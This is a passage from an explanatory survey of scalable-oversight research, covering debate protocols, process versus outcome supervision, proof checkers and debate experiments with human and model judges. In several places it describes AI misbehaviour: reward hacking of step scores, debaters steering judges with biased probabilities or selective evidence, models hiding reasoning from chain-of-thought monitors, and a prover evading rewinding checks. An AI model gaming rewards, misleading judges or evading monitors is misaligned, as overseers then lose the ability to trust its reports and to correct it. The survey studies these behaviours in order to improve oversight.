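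Prover-estimator debate returns to splitting a claim into parts so that nobody has to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2025 and corrected the main theorem in July 2026 (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2026). Alice, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. This continues until a human judges the last subclaim. In each round, Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

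In the RSA example, Alice now has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, whereas under the old rules Bob lost because he couldn't find the flaw in her argument. Suppose she splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. If one of these claims is false but neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever range Alice picks, her claim about it is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that range into ten again, his estimates are typically off by one point.

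The theorem shows that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to an amount proportional to her share of right answers, plus a small error. He needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more if each split has few parts. This holds even if Alice's splits are obfuscated. The theorem also guarantees an honest Alice a minimum average reward if she can answer every subquestion and her splits are stable.

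A split is stable if small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim is judged wrongly with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all of its q subclaims to be true, ρ is q. The 2025 version defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the mistake.

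If a true claim has only unstable arguments, Alice loses, so the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones in such cases. They suggest that mathematical proofs may be unstable in this way, since a proof can depend on every lemma. They also suggest that computer-checked proofs could handle these cases, while debate handles claims that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence.

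There are practical obstacles too. The bound on Bob's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. With d rounds, training may also need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, which is about a million for ρ = 4 and d = 10. Finally, the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the right answers at every step. Nobody could run that construction, so ordinary training would have to find him some other way.

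### Checking one prover at random

Debate also relies on one of the two systems arguing for the truth and being as capable as its opponent. In July 2026 Chen and colleagues proposed protocols that need only one prover. No such protocol can work efficiently for every computation that depends on human judgments. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all, much like the organiser looking for a single conflict. Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust computations, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgments change.

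In one version, the prover first writes down all the judgments used in the computation and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change the list later. It then proves, without human input, that these judgments lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks 2/ε judgments at random and compares them with real human answers. Because the computation is robust, the result can be false only if more than a fraction ε of the listed judgments are wrong. With ε = 1%, the verifier makes 200 comparisons, whether the list has ten thousand judgments or ten million. If the result is false, the chance of missing every wrong judgment is at most about 13%, and repeating the process lowers it.

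Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer could make many tasks robust. That should help with occasional slips, but not with mistakes most people share.

The cryptographic fingerprint limits the guarantee to provers that can't break the cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the fingerprint with rewinding, which requires the verifier to control the machine the prover runs on. The verifier saves the prover's state and restores it before each question, so the prover has no record of the other questions and can't adapt its answer to them. A false result gets through at most a third of the time, even if the prover has unlimited computing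 power, and repeating the check makes that probability as small as needed. The computation must still be robust, and the verifier generally has to read the computation's full description once beforehand.

Guan and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A small classifier guessed the digit from six pixels of an image, and the computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million such guesses. The verifier needed only about 80 of them to check the largest votes, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. They chose images where the right digit won clearly, so typically about 30% of the guesses could change without affecting the outcome. The classifier was right only 59.4% of the time on random six-pixel views. The protocol confirms which digit won the vote but doesn't show that it is the right one.

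Rewinding fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset. That would be a serious concern for an AI agent with access to files or the web.

### A right verdict from selected evidence

Even if a protocol gives the right verdict, the debate may affect what the judge believes about other questions. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater proves that it is by selecting accurate evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also blame the maintenance crew. The opponent has no reason to present evidence against that explanation, because nobody asked about the cause.

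Holland and colleagues prove a narrower result about doubly-efficient debate with varying human judgments. Alice's stated probabilities must be close to the truth but needn't be exact, so she can shift them all slightly up or down depending on some hidden fact. Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge successfully, and her chance of winning hardly changes. But the information the debate reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of rounds, until it levels off. With K = 1, the theorem covers only shifts below 1/2,400, so Δ²T would reach 1 only after about six million rounds. The theorem measures how much the judge could learn about the hidden fact, but doesn't establish whether the judge comes to believe something false.

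As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over recent rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds can reveal a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round, though it gives the judge more work. But this wouldn't stop a debater from presenting accurate evidence selectively, as in the bridge example, because every probability it states could be correct.

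### Where the basic judgments come from

Zhang and colleagues point out that in the theories of both doubly-efficient debate and single-prover protocols, human judgments are the standard of correctness. They instead study a person who may perform a check incorrectly. If someone performs each check correctly 99% of the time, a true claim that has to pass twenty checks may get through only about 82% of the time, even if the AI system answers every question well. Extra checks reduce false acceptance but increase false rejection. Bounding false acceptance also requires knowing how often each check would pass a false claim. For the schedule, that rate can be calculated from the number of requirements, but it usually can't be calculated for a question such as whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusion.

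Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open what happens if human judgments are wrong on some questions. Chen and colleagues' verifier is too weak to carry out the computation but has a description of it. They list as an open problem how to design a protocol for cases where nobody can describe the computation, which would include training AI to do tasks that people don't know how to do.

Research claims often fail one of these conditions. Before OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, nobody could have written down a procedure of practical length that would settle it. Once the proof was written, its steps could serve as that procedure, and number theorists could judge them. But for a claim about what caused an effect in an experiment, experts may disagree even about the basic judgments, such as whether a comparison was fair. If most of the raters were wrong about these, a protocol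 could work as intended and still give the wrong answer.

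## Training experiments that grade each step of the reasoning

The protocols above end with a person judging one step of an argument. Process supervision uses people's grades for each step to train a model or select among its answers. Researchers have compared it with outcome supervision, mostly on mathematics.

### A right answer from a wrong step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example from a model they trained on school arithmetic. The model was asked how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. Its first step correctly finds that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. Its second step includes the false claim that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplies 6 by 2 to get the right answer, 12.

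Outcome supervision labels this solution correct, while process supervision labels the first step correct and the second wrong. A reward model trained on many such step labels estimates the probability that each step of a new solution is correct. Suppose it gives the first step 0.98 and the second 0.10. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the step scores to score the whole solution, here about 0.10. A reward model trained on final answers gives only one score, the estimated chance that the final answer is right, which could reasonably be 0.95 for this solution.

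Suppose the model also writes a sound solution, in which Tyrion goes out six times in two days and uses two masks each time. If its steps score 0.97 and 0.96, the product is 0.93, so the process reward model picks it. There is no clear reason for the outcome reward model to score it higher than the other solution.

The scores can also guide training. Uesato and colleagues had a model write 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated this until the model reached an answer. They then trained the model on the resulting solutions. In the purest form of outcome supervision they tested, the model wrote whole solutions and was trained on those that ended in the right number, even if they contained a false step like the one with two days in a day.

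### Final-answer errors and reasoning errors

Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems where the model gives the wrong number. Reasoning error is the share of solutions with the right number that contain at least one wrong step. They treated imitating human-written solutions as a form of process supervision because the model learns from every step. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected which one to submit.

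| What the model learned from | How one solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
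| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows have nearly the same final-answer error, but the one trained on final answers made far more reasoning errors. An overseer who checked only final answers would have rated the two about equal. The reasoning figures are noisy, though. They come from 200 solutions per model, and the 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, or 31.7% if one rater were enough.

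In the last two rows, training on the process reward model's scores did no better than training on the outcome reward model's. This is probably because the outcome reward model had also learned to judge steps, although it was trained only on final answers. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time, which surprised Uesato and colleagues. They suspect the model learned to recognize correct steps because that is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not happen outside mathematics, because in arithmetic a wrong step seldom leads to the right number.

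### 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and far more labels. Their labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral. Most of the solutions ended in a wrong answer but had high scores from the current reward model, so the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller test, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

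Labelling stopped at the first wrong step. Step labels therefore add to a verdict on the whole solution only when the solution is flawed, by showing where the first mistake is.

A model based on GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 other problems. The process reward model picked one solution per problem, and 78.2% of its picks had the right final answer. Ranking solutions by their lowest step score instead of the product of their step scores made little difference (77.6%). The process reward model beat the outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more solutions, because it scored a few wrong ones too highly. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward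 model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

The process reward model could also accept a wrong solution. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The reward model accepted a model-written solution that counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one per colour, and answered 1/6. But after Alice's move Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

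It's not obvious why step labels helped. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome reward model's training data gave full credit to solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model as a stand-in for human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

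- a verdict on each step, up to the first mistake;
- one verdict on the whole solution, positive only if every step passed;
- one verdict based on the final answer.

The first kind worked best, and the second worked noticeably better than the third. Part of the gap between the first and third therefore comes from final-answer checking, which credits bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues think the first kind beat the second because, when a long solution is labelled only as wrong, the reward model has to infer where the error is.

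They consider the second kind the more relevant version of outcome supervision because they think competition problems exaggerate how often bad reasoning gets credit. But someone has to read all the reasoning to produce these labels, which removes most of the labor savings that make outcome supervision attractive.

Lightman and colleagues judged the chosen solutions by their final answers, so some of the 78.2% counted as correct may contain invalid steps. They also used the step scores only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether step scores stay reliable when a model learns to maximize them.

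### Why DeepSeek left step grading out of R1

One obstacle is the time it takes to label steps. Olympiad-level solutions took 16 minutes a step to grade for *Hard2Verify*. At that rate, 800,000 steps would take about 213,000 hours, or more than a hundred years of full-time work. Lightman and colleagues' problems were easier and their labellers presumably faster, but grading takes longer as the reasoning gets harder, which is also when overseers most need help.

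Researchers can automate step labels by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and recording how often it reaches the known answer. But this estimates the chance of success from that step, not whether the step is valid. After the faulty step about Tyrion's masks, nearly every continuation would end in 12, so the step would get a high score. A valid step that leaves a hard problem to solve might score only 10%. Another substitute for human labels is to match a step's numbers against a reference solution. When Uesato and colleagues tried a method based on intermediate results, final-answer error was 15.9%, compared with 14.1% for human step labels.

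Step scores can also be exploited. If the reward is the fraction of steps that are correct, a solution with one wrong step out of four earns 75%. Adding six trivial but true steps raises that to 90% without fixing the error. Multiplying the scores removes this incentive, but ten steps that score 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, so a model could gain by packing the same argument into fewer, longer steps, which are harder to check.

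DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models early in developing its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how AI research projects changed course, lists the reasons given in DeepSeek's report. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and whether an intermediate step was correct was hard to judge. Using a model to score the steps inevitably led to reward hacking, in which the model being trained found ways to score well without reasoning well. The scoring model also had to be retrained repeatedly.

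DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to check final answers and formatting on reasoning tasks, and R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a leading American school competition. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, attribute this to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. They also say rewards given by a model become easier to exploit as training goes on, and that tasks without a reliable verifier remain an open problem. This result favours outcome supervision where rules can check the answers, but rules can't check most research claims.

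A small experiment shows how a step reward can improve answers while damaging the reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on GSM8K with different mixtures of rewards. Their process reward was the fraction of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. Each result below comes from one training run.

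| Reward | Right final answers | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

The abstract says that process-only training made the reasoning more valid and closer to the reference length. But in the detailed results, the process-only model had the least valid reasoning, and its solutions strayed furthest from the reference length. Its answers often repeated steps or contradicted themselves. The validity figures cover only 45 questions, so 22% is about ten solutions. Still, the reward compared only the numbers, not the words around them, so it could easily have missed such contradictions. The process-only model probably also got some reward for right answers, because the last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the final answer.

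### Training a model to check whole proofs

In November 2025, ten months after R1, DeepSeek returned to grading the reasoning, this time for proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a checker that reads a whole proof, lists its problems and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. This avoids having to define a step, although the checker still has to examine the argument in detail.

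Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the checker earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But a checker could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting problems that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to decide whether the reported problems were real and justified the score, and made its verdict part of the first checker's reward. The average quality of the first checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second checker supplied both the reward and this quality measurement, so some of the gain may come from the first checker learning what the second checker scores highly.

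Shao and colleagues then used the first checker's scores to train a model that writes proofs. When asked to write a proof and judge it in one go, this model tended to call its proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. They therefore based about a quarter of the model's reward on how accurately it assessed its own proof.

As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. They had the checker read each new proof many times and used the second checker to confirm any problems it reported. A proof got the lowest score if enough reports giving it that score were confirmed, and a 1 if no problem was confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment. But if the checker misses the same mistake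 in every reading, the procedure labels the proof correct, and training then teaches the checker to keep missing it.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote and revised many proofs until one passed all 64 checks or the model had completed 16 rounds of revision. Experts found that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

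### When every check has to agree

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) adapted this method for NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. At the 2026 IMO, their system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. Two versions of the model, one trained on examples and the other by reinforcement learning, each judged every proof eight times. The search accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. The system then used 48 more judgments per finalist to choose which proof to submit. In tests with a single version of the model, at least 60 judgments had to agree.

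They chose such a strict rule because a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof, while a falsely rejected proof usually stays in the pool and can be revised. They compared rules on 300 proofs, many of them difficult cases. The last two columns of the table use these rates in the formula for the fraction of accepted answers that are right.

| Judgments that must give full marks | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accepted proofs that are right, if half are right | If 1% are right |
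|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8, original model | 31.6% | 22.8% | 71% | 2% |
| 8 of 8, example-trained version | 4.5% | 69.1% | 87% | 6% |
| 12 of 16, both trained versions | 25.4% | 30.9% | 73% | 3% |
| 14 of 16, both trained versions | 17.0% | 59.4% | 70% | 2% |
| 16 of 16, both trained versions | 1.1% | 81.3% | 94% | 15% |

Requiring unanimity sharply reduces false acceptance but rejects four out of five right proofs. If only 1% of proofs were right, most of the accepted ones would still be wrong. The rates could differ on ordinary proofs, because this set was deliberately hard. The 1.1% false acceptance rate rests on just two accepted wrong proofs. Three other AI models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, decided which proofs were right, and if they share a weakness with Nemotron, the true rate is higher.

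The judgments were far from independent. If each had independently passed half of all wrong proofs, all 16 would pass a given wrong proof about once in 65,000 times. Yet all 16 gave the two wrong proofs full marks, as did eight more judgments by the original model. One proof had only a small formal slip. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion.

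Adding a different checker helped more than adding another similar one would have. The version trained on examples accepted eight wrong proofs on its own. Adding the version trained by reinforcement learning removed six of them, while adding the original model removed two.

At the IMO itself, the search accepted proofs for four problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks. It accepted no proof for the other two, so the system submitted its highest-ranked attempts, which earned one point each. Both the system's own checker and the outside models had estimated the total at about 32 points, compared with the official 30. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot shared by the models.

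### From competition problems to research

Nearly all of these experiments used problems with known answers. Uesato and colleagues' raters had a reference solution beside them, and Lightman and colleagues' labellers could see the right final answer. Neither experiment therefore measured how well people grade steps when they can't solve the problem themselves and have no solution or answer to compare with. The checkers in the two olympiad systems worked without reference solutions, which is closer to research. But people who set competition problems know that each one has a solution, whereas a research conjecture may be false, and then any proof of it is wrong. None of these experiments measured how often a checker would accept a proof of a false conjecture.

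Graders also need to agree on what a correct step is. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their step labels because raters disagreed too often or a problem was ambiguous, even though the problems were school arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues admitted labellers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on a screening test. If experts disagree about whether an experiment used a fair comparison, training on their grades may teach a model to follow particular experts' opinions.

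Lightman and colleagues introduced the neutral label for steps that are correct but make no progress. Early in the project, when labellers built solutions one step at a time, some got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that brought them no closer to an answer. An argument can also fail because it leaves something out. A proof about all whole numbers that deals only with even ones may contain no false step, so multiplying its step scores could give it a high score. A checker that reads the whole proof is more likely to notice the gap.

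Uesato and colleagues suggest that mathematics understates the value of grading the process. Bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers in mathematics, so rewarding right answers also encourages good reasoning. In other settings, a system can be rewarded for bad conduct. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might learn to manipulate its users, whereas grading each action on its merits wouldn't reward it for later changes in their preferences. But graders must then understand the actions. Someone who can't design a computer chip can still measure its power use, but grading each design decision takes an expert. Uesato and colleagues recommend grading outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and grading the process elsewhere.

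Finally, grading each step requires the model to write out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two tests of this written reasoning, often called a chain of thought: whether a person can follow it, and whether it contains all the reasoning the answer needed. Passing both wouldn't prove that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training on the written reasoning, as step-by-step grading does, could make it a less faithful record, although it also suggests that process supervision could help people supervise tasks that are hard to evaluate.

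Models are also getting better at working without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to lower perplexity (better prediction of text) before any further training, and to some changes in model design. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026), draganover collected further evidence for the link with perplexity and urged all the leading laboratories to publish their figures.

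Hidden reasoning matters less for a proof, because the written argument either establishes the theorem or doesn't, however the model found it. Empirical research depends more on choices made along the way. If a model considers several ways to analyse a dataset and writes up only the most favourable, every written step may deserve full marks. A grader would need to see the alternatives to object, and there is no record of them if the model didn't write them down.

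## Experiments in which people or weaker models judge debates

Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Many experiments bear on this, and most share a design. The experimenters take a question whose answer they know and show the judge two possible answers, one right and one wrong. They handicap the judge, either by hiding a text that the debaters can read or by picking a judge less skilled than the debaters. They then measure how often the judge chooses the right answer without help, after a debate, and after a consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for one answer and may take questions.

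### Which side the consultant argues

Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts the consultant then scores 50%, the same as guessing, so a higher score shows that the judge can tell some good arguments from bad ones.

Assigning consultants the right and wrong answers equally often makes debate look better by comparison, because an AI system giving its own opinion is usually right more than half the time. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described a model judge that believed the consultant about 90% of the time. With evenly assigned sides, such a judge scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. If the consultant instead argues for the answer it prefers, and is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. A debate that also brought the judge to 70% would look 20 points better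 than consultancy with assigned sides, but no better than consultancy with a free choice.

Researchers call the free-choice version open consultancy. It is closer to ordinary use, in which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, people often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer. Fabien Roger, who proposed it in 2024, argued that experimenters should also train the consultant to be convincing, since otherwise it is too easy to beat. Assigning sides is still useful for testing how judges cope with a system that is trying to mislead them, which can't be tested with an honest consultant that is mostly right.

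### A missing text and a missing skill

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran two experiments with it in 2022. People who knew the text wrote an argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and judges who hadn't read all of the text chose between the two answers. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, even with a second round of counter-arguments. Extracts that people had picked from the text did make them more accurate.

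Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges who couldn't see the text were right 84% of the time after a debate between people, compared with 74% after a consultancy with assigned sides. Many mistakes in consultancies happened because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence. Debates between copies of GPT-4 showed no such advantage over consultancy.

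By 2024 the models had improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between models raised the accuracy of weaker model judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. A stronger consultant made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether or not it was right. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to win debates, which raised judge accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants brought no similar gain.

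All of these judges could have understood the text if they had seen it, so a debater could win by quoting the sentence that settled the question. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that part of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than from weighing arguments. In research, the judge can usually read everything but may lack the background, as Gowers did with the unit distance proof.

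Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used only models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). When sides were assigned, debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters could read, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything. Debate sometimes lowered accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. When the models could choose their side, debate had no consistent advantage over consultancy in overall accuracy, because it raised accuracy when the model under oversight was wrong but lowered it when the model was right.

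*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a judge can keep up as the debaters improve. It rated overseers and the systems they oversaw on the Elo scale used for chess players, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent would take about 91% of the points. With the system 400 points above its overseer, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% in a search for sabotaged code, and 9.4% in a war game. These rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate's higher rate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing between two sides is right half the time by guessing.

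On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Engels and colleagues found that stronger judges did better and that stronger debaters didn't make the judge's task harder. But the questions stayed equally difficult, so more capable judges may have known more of the answers already, and the debates may have helped little.

### Judges who already know the AI system's answer

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment began with no strong opinion. A real overseer often knows the AI system's answer and may look for reasons to agree with it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people in this position. The questions came from law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

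In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, on their own and then again after chatting with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done slightly better by accepting the answers the model gave when asked directly.

Each person had exactly one question that the model's direct answer got wrong, and only 72 of the 192 people answered that question correctly. On the other questions, about 82% of final answers were right. If everyone who got the first kind of question wrong had sided with the model, the false acceptance rate was about 62% and the false rejection rate about 18%. About 80% of the model answers that people accepted were then right, slightly more than the 75% of all its answers that were right.

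Not all of the 72 successes are evidence of good judgment. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Recchia and colleagues note that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong.

Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. In an unplanned analysis, they did better when the model was wrong, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had seen with model judges.

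In the second experiment, people had more time and better tools. 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They saw GPT-4's answer before they started searching, and some also got a list of points to investigate that GPT-4 had written. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts judged that only about half of even the high-priority points would be useful to a non-expert.

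After researching the questions, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same was true in a second wave, which paid a $15 bonus for each right answer. An explanation that is wrong on one crucial point will still pass most spot checks, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever a search supported any part of the model's explanation.

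Seeing the answer may not have been to blame, because the questions that GPT-4 gets wrong may be ones where the available web pages also mislead people. Ten other people who did the same research without any AI help were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who saw GPT-4's answers. But their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With ten people this is only weak evidence, but it would make sense if seeing a model's answer pulled both weak and strong researchers towards the model's own accuracy.

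Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging 2022 result from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, who reported that people chatting with a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, people who ended up right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. A replication found a larger gap, 3.6 against 5.8. Recchia and colleagues think many people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy would beat either one alone without anybody catching the model in a mistake, and its advantage would fade as models came to know everything the people knew.

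The message counts are only indirect evidence for this, because hard questions probably take longer to discuss whatever strategy people use. The pattern also did not appear on QuALITY, where Bowman and colleagues had found a benefit too.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested debate as a way to grade a stronger model's work. A model wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judges could see the whole problem, so their only disadvantage was skill. The study compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic. The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with a hidden rule to work out.

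Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The last column of the table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem for itself.

| Writer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (writer / judge) | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself (consultancy / debate) |
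|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

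Where debate helped, it cut the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points and left the false rejection rate about the same. Reducing false acceptances matters more for training than reducing false rejections, because accepted errors are rewarded. A simpler judge prompt halved the gain in the first row, to 7.3 points, mainly because consultancy worked better with that prompt.

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the three successful pairs and the two unsuccessful ones. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized what the critic had said without checking the solution. Five pairs are too few to show which difference matters more, or whether both simply reflect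 more capable models. Elasky and colleagues seem to have leaned towards the capability explanation since then. In a June rewrite of their blog post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which adds mathematics problems, they write that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who also read the rebuttals reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the critic's quality roughly limited how well the judge could do. If the critic shares the writer's blind spots, which is likely when they are the same model, the judge will probably miss the same errors.

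### People and models judging the same debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and model judges in October. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One pair concerned whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. The 507 human participants were split among five versions of the experiment, and about half of those in each version started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

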